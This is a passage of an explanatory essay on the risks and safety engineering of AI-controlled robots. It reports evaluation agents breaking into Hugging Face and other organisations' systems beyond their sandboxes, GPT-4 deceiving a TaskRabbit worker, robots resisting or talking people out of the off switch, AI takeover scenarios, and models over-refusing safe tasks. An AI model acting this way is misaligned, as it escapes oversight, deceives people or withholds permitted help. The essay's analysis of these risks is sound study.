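The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the code is for. If the AI always asks first, it scores 1 point on average. The best strategy averages 1.75 points, and in it the AI runs the old-system code without asking, because the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly. So even a perfectly helpful AI with a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without permission. This result is relevant to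 embodied AI because a robot may have sensors its owner lacks and may react faster.

The off-switch game's other assumptions are easier to criticise. It assumes that asking the person first has no drawback, but nobody would keep a household robot that asked before every movement. The game also has only one round, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, because the original paper's assumptions about both were typically unrealistic.

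Clark also worries about a robot that has a kind goal and regards it as settled. Such a robot would have no reason to get rid of people, but it could gain by influencing the few who control the switch. For example, a care robot might look after its owner very well while talking them out of ever using the switch.

### Actions that nobody can list

Safety engineers can usually list what an industrial arm will pick up, where it will move and who will be nearby. Such a list is much harder to make for a general robot. If a household robot could do 50 things with each of 200 objects, it would have 10,000 possible actions and 100 million sequences of two. Nearly all of these sequences would be harmless, but no team could check them one by one.

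Amodei and colleagues contrast this with a robot helicopter that engineers program to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A fixed rule works there because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Northeastern Global News' *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which Russell explained that people can forbid the bad solutions they think of, but can't anticipate every solution a more intelligent machine might find. He gave the example of a domestic robot that cooks the family cat because it knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

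Engineers can prevent many harmful actions they didn't foresee by limiting a robot's force and speed, because a robot with weak motors can't punch hard, whatever it is trying to do. These limits do little about harms that need hardly any force, such as leaving the gas on or giving a child the wrong pills. Dexterity makes some of these harms more likely, since most of today's robots couldn't open a child-resistant cap but one with hands as good as an adult's could.

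No robot yet has such a wide range of skills, so this part of the case is mostly a forecast. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. That fits the argument, but a faster pace of work or more contact with machines could also explain it.

### One fault in many robots

Robots that run the same model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas people make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous error on any given day. If the errors are independent, there will be about one a day. If they all come from a single flaw that affects every robot together, the long-run average is the same, but the robots could go 27 years without an error, which would look like proof that they were safe, and then make 10,000 in one day.

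Real faults would usually be shared by some robots but not all. General models make faults more widely shared, because one model can control many kinds of robot. A flaw in a welding robot's program affects only welding robots, but a flaw in a widely used general model could affect robots in kitchens, hospitals and warehouses at the same time, perhaps after a software update.

During the San Francisco power cut, so many Waymo cars followed the same reasonable rule at once that they blocked junctions. Perlo and colleagues imagine a much worse case, in which a swarm of robots gets stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself.

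Shared software also has an advantage, since a developer can correct a fault in every robot overnight, whereas each new worker has to learn the same lesson separately. Shared software will probably make everyday accidents rarer but the worst accidents larger.

### Deliberate misuse

A robot with no harmful goals of its own is still dangerous if somebody uses it to hurt people. General intelligence makes it more useful for this purpose because it can carry out orders in places its makers never planned for, without a skilled operator. Anyone who wants to seize power by force has long needed many other people to cooperate, and generally intelligent robots could remove that need. Perlo and colleagues mention the possibility of a coup that uses embodied AI, though this is only speculation so far.

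Perlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-controlled drones designed to kill were already in use, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat. Unlike a robot with a misspecified goal, such a weapon is dangerous when it works as its users intend. Better recognition could help these weapons avoid civilians, but it could also let a commander send out far more of them, with fewer people in a position to question an order.

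Civilian robots can also be misused. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercial robots run by language models inherit weaknesses in those models' safeguards. A more intelligent robot might be better at recognising and refusing a harmful order, which is one purpose of the constitutions that some developers have written for robots. Such refusals could protect people from a criminal with a household humanoid, but not from an army, which would buy weapons that carry out lethal orders.

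## The case that the danger does not depend on a body

A criminal using a household humanoid can hurt only the people the robot can reach. Many people who fear AGI worry more about a system with no robot body, which could break into computers, persuade or pay people to act for it, or help someone start a pandemic. If they are right, keeping AGI out of robots would not keep people safe.

Geoffrey Hinton argued at a conference in 2023 that an AI much smarter than people would be extremely good at manipulating them. He said that anyone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, alluding to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Hinton also worries about robot soldiers, but he thinks AI could be dangerous without them.

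Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the most extreme position. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity, because its goals would differ from people's and power would help it achieve them. They think it could start without a body, by making money online and hiring people who never learned that their employer was a machine, which would give it access to laboratories and factories.

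They don't claim to know how an AI would win. An amateur who plays a chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves, and they think people would be in the same position. But chess gives both sides equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts with too few pieces can lose to a beginner, and an AI on a server might start with little more than an internet connection. How much harm it could do depends on what it could achieve through hacking, persuasion and money.

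An AI without a body could still do a lot with money, since many people already run companies mainly by sending messages and making payments. There is little direct evidence of AI doing the same. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight and got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The evaluators had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, so the model was far from hiring people on its own.

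### Break-ins by AI agents

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises METR's investigation. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past an evaluation of their hacking skills.

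The damage appears to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. It detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, which shows that defenders can use these tools too.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A risky model can therefore do harm even if a company doesn't release it, because the company still has to run it to study it.

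Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but this rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to hack anything.

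These incidents show that AI can harm strangers without a body and without anyone intending it. They were still far from a catastrophe, and none of the accounts describes an injury. The companies were testing the agents' ability to hack, so the agents were already trying to break into something, and their goal was a good score rather than power. An AI that aimed to do much worse would have to stay hidden for a long time and gain control of something people can't easily do without.

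Cotra (2026) helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone else. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judges that the attack feels more than halfway from the AI misbehaviour of six months earlier to a full takeover. The route she describes starts with control of the AI company itself, and she doesn't mention robots. But nobody has a scale for measuring how close the attack came to a takeover, and the second half could be much harder than the first.

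### How well AI persuades people

An AI with no hands would need people to do its physical work. It might also need to talk its supervisors out of stopping it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI has become. In three of them, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a person arguing for the statement.

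The human persuaders included 56 top competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI models shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

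The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A conversation with the unlimited AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the limited version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

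In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation per participant by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

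The study doesn't come close to showing that AI could talk someone into helping cause a catastrophe. Participants had volunteered for paid conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Getting an engineer to disable a safety system would be far harder than getting a stranger to give away 21 pence. But each experiment measured the effect of a short conversation, whereas an AI assistant could talk to the same official every day for years.

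An AI might not need extraordinary persuasion to gain influence. In the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, a misaligned system called Agent-5 gains it through office politics, lobbying and good advice. According to a note in the scenario, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its main advantage is that officials depend on it for nearly everything, so they have strong reasons to keep trusting it.

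### What forecasters expect

Forecasters also expect most large AI accidents and attacks to come through computer systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of its expert survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%.

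If such an event happens, the experts give it a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Only some of these causes involve a machine that moves. The top two can cause physical damage, such as a power cut or chemical leak, entirely through software.

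The event in the question could also be much smaller than the word "catastrophe" suggests, since fifty deaths would be enough to count and many plane crashes kill more people than that. The threshold of a hundred billion dollars is harder to reach. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, and one estimate put the cost to the largest US companies at about $5.4 billion. An AI-driven failure would have to cost nearly twenty times that much to count on cost alone.

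The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses before 2030.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

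In the rapid case, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, so they think most of the danger would come from AI. Some of the more optimistic forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything so deadly happened.

The 10% figure is weaker support than it appears for the view that the danger does not depend on a body. The institute's rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks, so the forecasters were imagining a world with very capable robots. Nobody seems to have asked them about a world with superintelligent software and clumsy robots, which would be a more useful comparison.

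### Whether a takeover would need robots

The strongest reason to think bodies matter is that AI runs on hardware that people maintain. Workers repair power lines, deliver fuel and replace failed parts in data centres. Chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, most of which depend on people too. If a superintelligence killed everyone tomorrow, its electricity would probably fail within days or weeks, and it couldn't make new chips. To keep running, a system would need people to do this work until it had enough robots to replace them.

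*AI 2027* follows this order. In its summary of the worse ending, the AI releases a biological weapon only once people have built enough robots. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is similar: the fictional AI Sable needs people to keep civilisation going until machines can do the work. So even the people most worried about AI without a body give robots a large part in their accounts of human extinction.

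But people could lose control much earlier. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and mass production of robots begins the next year. By then Agent-5 advises most senior officials and controls its developer's computers. It could keep people alive and busy for as long as it needed their work without having to obey them, much as a government depends on workers.

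An AI could also cause mass deaths even if it had no way to survive afterwards. It might miscalculate, or have a goal that it could complete before the power failed. A person could use it to help make a weapon. An AI's need for robots is therefore a good reason to doubt that a rational AI would exterminate people early, but it gives little reason to doubt that other catastrophes could happen.

Some critics doubt that the killing would work even with robots in place. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that better defences could make the scenario's biological attack implausible. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor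 of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each case to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences it would barely spread. Constant monitoring for new viruses would also make a secret release harder.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks biology gives an attacker an easy win. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, because in that story the AI has already captured the government and would presumably be running the defences. Buterin's proposed defences would do the most good if people built them before handing over that much control.

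### The industrial explosion

How long an AI would need people depends largely on how fast robots could build more robots. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which AI and robots make physical production grow faster and faster. In its account, AI first directs human workers, which raises their output without any new robots. Fully automated factories then take over, and much smaller machines might eventually follow.

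*AI 2027* has the same first step. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell builders exactly how to construct factories, in special zones where governments have waived most rules. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month, and a fully autonomous version of this economy would double in size about once a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors find this plausible partly because a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

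Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from economic data. He starts from US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and the buildings and equipment they used. He assumes that machines do all the work and asks how fast the economy could grow if it used its output to build more of itself. He calculates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years when he allows for construction time.

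The result sounds far-fetched because real economies take decades to double. Binder says they grow slowly because rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all the output could go into growth. Even an economy that set aside half of its output for people would double about every 20 months.

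Binder also answers some common objections. If one task in twenty still needed people, for example, people could move into those tasks from all the others, and production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He estimates that robots and computer chips would make up such a small share of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth.

Binder's argument depends on AGI being able to control robots as well as workers use their own hands. He thinks it would, because any system that could do every remote job would have the skills to operate machinery. The failures in Butter-Bench are a reason for doubt, although those models were nowhere near AGI. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on an effective altruism forum objected more broadly that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible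 but gives very little idea of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its owners reinvested nearly everything, and people might prefer to spend more on houses and holidays, or to pass a law against such rapid growth.

### From 82,000 robots a year to a billion

Today's humanoid industry shows how far production would have to grow. Suppose that manufacturers ship 82,000 humanoids in 2026, as in the projection that Rachman and colleagues quote. The number of years needed to reach a billion a year is

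n = log(1,000,000,000 / 82,000) / log(g)

where g is the factor by which output grows each year. If output doubles yearly, n is 13.6, or about 14 years. Shipments grew about 33-fold between 2024 and 2026 on these figures, which is 5.7-fold a year. At that rate it would take about five years.

| Year | Doubling every year | Growing 5.7-fold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| 2028 | 330,000 | 2.7 million |
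| 2030 | 1.3 million | 88 million |
| 2032 | 5.2 million | 2.9 billion |
| 2036 | 84 million | |
| 2040 | 1.3 billion | |

The table illustrates exponential growth and is not a forecast. The faster column is especially unrealistic, because multiplying output several times over is much easier when an industry starts from almost nothing and needs to open only a few factories. The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites an estimate closer to 60,000 for 2026, which would delay the slower column by less than six months.

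*AI 2027* puts robot production at a million a month at the end of 2028, well above even the faster column for that year. This would take relatively little material, since twelve million 70 kg robots, a year's output at that rate, would weigh less than 1% as much as the roughly 90 million vehicles the world makes each year. The difficulty would be converting so many factories and suppliers within about a year.

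An AI could stop depending on people with fewer than a billion robots. The International Energy Agency counts about 67 million energy workers worldwide. If each works 40 hours a week, about 16 million robots could replace them all by running around the clock and doing as much per hour as a person. The AI would also need robots for mining, transport and chipmaking, which might raise the total several times over. If production in *AI 2027* doubled yearly from the end of 2028, factories would have built about 30 million more robots by mid-2030, when the AI kills almost everyone, so the scenario's timing is at least roughly self-consistent.

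Several shortages would slow the growth. Binder expects the machine tools that make robot parts to run short early on, and electricity supply to take about four years to double even in a boom. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels would stretch the doubling time to nearly two years. Robots also need motors, precision gears and magnets made with rare-earth metals. If each humanoid used a kilogram of these magnets, building a billion humanoids a year would take a million tonnes annually, several times what the world makes now. In 2025 Elon Musk said China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were already affecting production of Tesla's Optimus.

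Commercial forecasts are slower, and they don't assume AGI. Bank of America projects 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030, according to Fortune (2026), which is close to the figure in the yearly-doubling column. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects just over 510,000. According to I-Connect007, the research firm Berg Insight expects 26 million a year by 2040, less than 3% of a billion.

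Demand could also fall short. Deloitte notes that annual sales of industrial robots, a far more mature product whose uses buyers already know, have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021. Humanoid sales could level off in the same way once makers have sold to all the merely curious buyers, unless better AI lets the robots do much more useful work.

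## The case that an intelligent robot can be made safe

Few people will want even a clever household robot unless they trust it around children and hot stoves. Yann LeCun and many roboticists think engineers can earn that trust by designing safety in from the start. Robotics laboratories usually plan to do this in layers. One layer might limit how fast the robot approaches a person, another check whether an instruction makes sense, and a third cut power to the motors.

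Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. If the same bad camera image misleads all of them, close to 1% of dangerous actions could get past.

### LeCun's guardrails

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He is still optimistic that they can be made safe, because he thinks intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate and nobody has to give a machine that wish. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse the two because humans evolved as a social species that competes for status.

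This is a good answer to the worry that a robot will crave power, but it doesn't answer Stuart Russell's concern. His coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch only because it can't fetch coffee while switched off. LeCun relies on a different design to solve that problem, which he calls objective-driven AI. In his slides, LeCun (2024) writes that it should be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

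Yann LeCun considers LLMs inherently unsafe, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Further training can make a dangerous output less likely but can't rule it out, and a robot often can't take back a wrong movement. He also objects that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which he told an audience at Brown "might be dangerous".

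An objective-driven robot would plan with a world model like the ones AMI Labs is working on. It would discard every sequence of actions that it predicts will break a safety rule, or guardrail, and choose the best of the rest. In symbols, it picks the actions that

minimise C(ŝ_T), subject to G_i(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t

Here ŝ_t is the predicted state of the world at step t, C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G_i is above zero whenever a state breaks guardrail i.

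Suppose a robot is carrying tea across a kitchen. The direct route takes 20 seconds but passes within reach of a toddler, and the other route takes 30. A robot that loses points for going near toddlers might accept the loss to save ten seconds. With a guardrail, the robot rejects the direct route before comparing times, however much time that route would save. LeCun gives similarly simple examples of guardrails, such as not swinging an arm that holds a knife when people are nearby.

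LeCun says such a system is built so that it can't break its guardrails, but this is true only of the states it predicts. If the world model wrongly predicts that the toddler will sit still, the robot can obey every guardrail and still spill the tea on her. LeCun concedes that the world model may be inaccurate and that designers may get the cost function wrong, but he says engineers can find and test for these failures, unlike those of an LLM.

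That may be true of a knife, but a guardrail such as "don't harm people" seems harder to test, because somebody first has to turn it into a function G that gives the right answer in every kitchen. His preferred kind of world model is also designed to leave out details that are hard to predict, and a guardrail can't protect fingers if the model leaves them out.

A planner also tends to find the mistakes in its own rules. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post about LeCun's design, discusses the worry that an inventive AI would search for odd situations that its cost function wrongly rates as good. Suppose a guardrail rejects 99.9% of dangerous plans. A robot that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that pass, and it will choose one of them if it scores better than every safe plan. A more capable planner considers more plans, so it needs a better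 guardrail.

LeCun thinks recent events support him. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called the summer's break-ins by AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. In Seoul, he repeated that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

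Better sandboxes probably would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the best-funded AI companies in the world didn't build them. The fact that a risk can be prevented doesn't mean it will be. LeCun also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That sounds more like Russell's argument than a rebuttal of it, since what the companies asked for wasn't what they wanted.

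Yoshua Bengio proposes almost the opposite remedy, a core model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions, on top of which people could build and constrain more capable systems (Fortune, 2026). A robot has to pursue some goal to do anything, so such a model might work best in a robot as a checker. It would estimate the chance of harm before each action, though it would still need a definition of harm.

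### Why Asimov's laws fail

The most famous rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Asimov's laws of robotics fail in "Runaround". People send a robot called Speedy to collect a material they badly need, but there is danger at the source. Speedy approaches to obey the order and retreats to protect himself, so he runs in circles until a human walks into danger and the first law, which requires him to protect humans, overrides the other two.

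The laws have worse problems as a specification for a real machine. They don't define "harm" or allow for probability. Handing someone a cup of coffee carries a tiny risk of a burn, so a robot that took the first law literally would refuse to do it. The law's clause on inaction would also require the robot to stop people from cycling, smoking or climbing ladders. And the law would forbid it to perform surgery, because a surgeon has to cut patients to save them.

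For decades, programmers also had no way to put such sentences into a computer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists who said in 2009 that they couldn't use Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle, because a robot's software can now read English rules and apply them to a scene. But someone still has to choose the rules, and the model can misapply them.

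For safety, roboticists now mostly combine simple mathematical limits on distance, speed and force with language models that interpret the meaning of an action.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

A control barrier function is a mathematical way to keep a machine inside a safe region. For a robot near a person, engineers might define

h = d − d_min

where d is the distance between them and d_min is the closest the robot may come. The robot is safe while h is zero or more. To keep it there, the controller never lets h shrink faster than a constant α times h. If the person is standing still, h shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so the rule becomes

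v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α at 1 per second and d_min at 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If it starts at 2 metres and always moves at this speed limit, it will be 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.70 metres away after two. In theory, it gets ever closer to 0.5 metres without reaching it.

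If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit falls to α(d − d_min) − w. If the limit is negative, the robot has to back away.

| Distance | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | Stop | Back away at 1 m/s |

In practice the rule works as a filter between the neural network and the motors. The network commands a movement, and the filter passes on the closest movement that obeys the rule. If the command is to approach at 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at 2 metres away but halves it at 1 metre. The filter treats the same command in the same way whether the network is clever, confused or malicious.

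This guarantee is much stronger than any that can be given for a language model, but it depends on several assumptions. If the sensor overestimates distances by 30 centimetres, the robot will stop 20 centimetres from the person instead of 50. A robot in a corner can't back away. If a child runs at a robot at 3 metres per second, the robot would have to start retreating when she was 3.5 metres away, and few household robots would be fast enough or have the room.

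The filter also does not account for what the robot is doing. Half a metre is too far for a robot helping someone out of a chair and may be too close for one carrying boiling oil. Something other than the filter has to set the distance, and that requires understanding the situation.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Semantic safety is a robot's ability to recognize when an action would be harmful in context. A robot with this ability wouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, though neither action involves a collision. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test for it.

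In each test question, the model being tested reads a situation and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is undesirable. People supplied the correct answers. The situations came from two main sources. One was a set of ordinary photographs from robots and head-mounted cameras. An AI model proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The other was a US database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments, which an AI model used to write situations leading up to an accident.

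The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all are training data that no person has labelled. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

Sermanet and colleagues also used the photographs to write robot constitutions, lists of rules in plain English that a model reads before it judges an instruction. For each dangerous scene, a model wrote a rule that would have prevented the harm. Software then merged thousands of rules and dropped those that repeated or contradicted others. To refine a rule, a model generated a case in which following it would go wrong and amended the rule, repeating this up to ten times.

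They tested each constitution in two ways. In the normal test, the model applied the constitution. In the adversarial test, they imitated a model that somebody has corrupted by telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it still had to obey the constitution. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Constitution given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
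| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short rules based on what a good person would do | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Generated constitution with the best average score, about 298,000 characters | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal test, constitutions made little difference. Asimov's laws added only 1.5 points, presumably because the model could already recognize harm fairly well. The generated constitution's main advantage was in the adversarial test. Corrupting a model changes how it interprets "be good" much more than how it interprets a rule against leaving a fenced area. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of constitutions, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question.

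The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the generated constitution's two scores. Even in the normal test, about one answer in eight was wrong. Some mistakes would be harmless, as when a model in a live demonstration told a user not to cut a banana because it was fragile. But a robot that wrongly refuses a safe request could also wrongly agree to a harmful one.

Sermanet and colleagues, who don't claim that a constitution is enough, propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each command before it reaches the motors. In a small test with seven dangerous driving situations, a checker with one generated constitution caught every harmful command from a model that attackers had already fooled. They assumed that the attackers hadn't fooled the checker too, and they didn't build the complete system.

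### What happens when language models direct robots

Other researchers got much worse results from language models in the same period. Andrew Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave several models everyday and harmful tasks for a robot, and every model failed. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to wave a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. One proposed that a robot show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

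How researchers pose the question may explain part of the difference. Asking a model whether an instruction is undesirable hints that something may be wrong, while an owner who asks a robot to move a wheelchair out of the way gives no such hint.

DeepMind's own follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), also found weaknesses when it tested leading models on new injury scenarios. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury from a written description. On videos of similar accidents, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude's 27% lower. No model scored above 74% at judging whether a proposed action would reduce the danger.

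Models were also bad at respecting a robot's physical limits. For example, Jindal and colleagues told them that the robot couldn't lift anything over 20 kg, then asked them to point to objects in a picture that it could safely handle. The models pointed to an unsuitable object between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones, but all the models did better with more time to reason.

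The newest test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 2026 models. It gave them 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of images. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences it could also try to recover from a failure or call a person. An answer was fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the hazard and proposed a workable next step. The table shows results for the sequences.

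| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead with a harmful task | Didn't simply go ahead with a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 2.5% | 52.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

The best general models now accept almost no harmful tasks on this test, so the knife-waving that Hundt and colleagues found may be rare in them. But RoboBrain, a small model designed for robots, went ahead with five harmful tasks in six. The general models are more likely to err by being too careful, which is safer, but may lead owners to switch off a robot's safeguards.

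Recognising a danger was also easier than dealing with it. In 27.1% of the sequences where Astra correctly identified both the need for precautions and the risk, it failed to propose adequate precautions. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, both scored higher overall but called for human help too early when the robot could have recovered by itself.

None of these tests measures how often a robot would hurt someone. Cui and colleagues used AI-generated video rather than a moving robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, warns that even safety scores from interactive simulations don't necessarily transfer to real robots. The results do suggest that common sense about danger is improving along with general ability, which supports the optimists. But a model that gets two in five decisions at least partly wrong shouldn't be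 the only safeguard when a robot is near a child.

### Bodies that can do less harm

Engineers can also design a robot's body so that its mistakes do less harm, however badly its software fails. Halving the mass of a moving arm halves its kinetic energy, and halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Small motors limit how hard the arm can push, whatever the software commands.

Wheels solve much of the emergency-stop problem, because a robot on a low, wide base stays upright when its power is off. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but that seems a good trade-off in a flat hospital ward or a single-storey home, and a robot that mainly loads dishwashers doesn't seem to need legs.

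A hardware off switch cuts power to the motors without sending a request to the robot's computer, so the AI can't ignore it. The robot could still stand in front of the switch or talk its owner out of using it. A wireless switch that people carry would help with the first problem. Neither kind would stop an AI that was also running somewhere else.

These choices also limit how much a robot can help people. Lifting a 70 kg patient takes nearly 700 newtons, several times the force that the usual contact limits allow against a person's chest. A care robot strong enough to lift a patient is therefore also strong enough to hurt someone. For the most useful robots, safety has to come at least partly from control and judgement.

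### Standards and laws in December 2026

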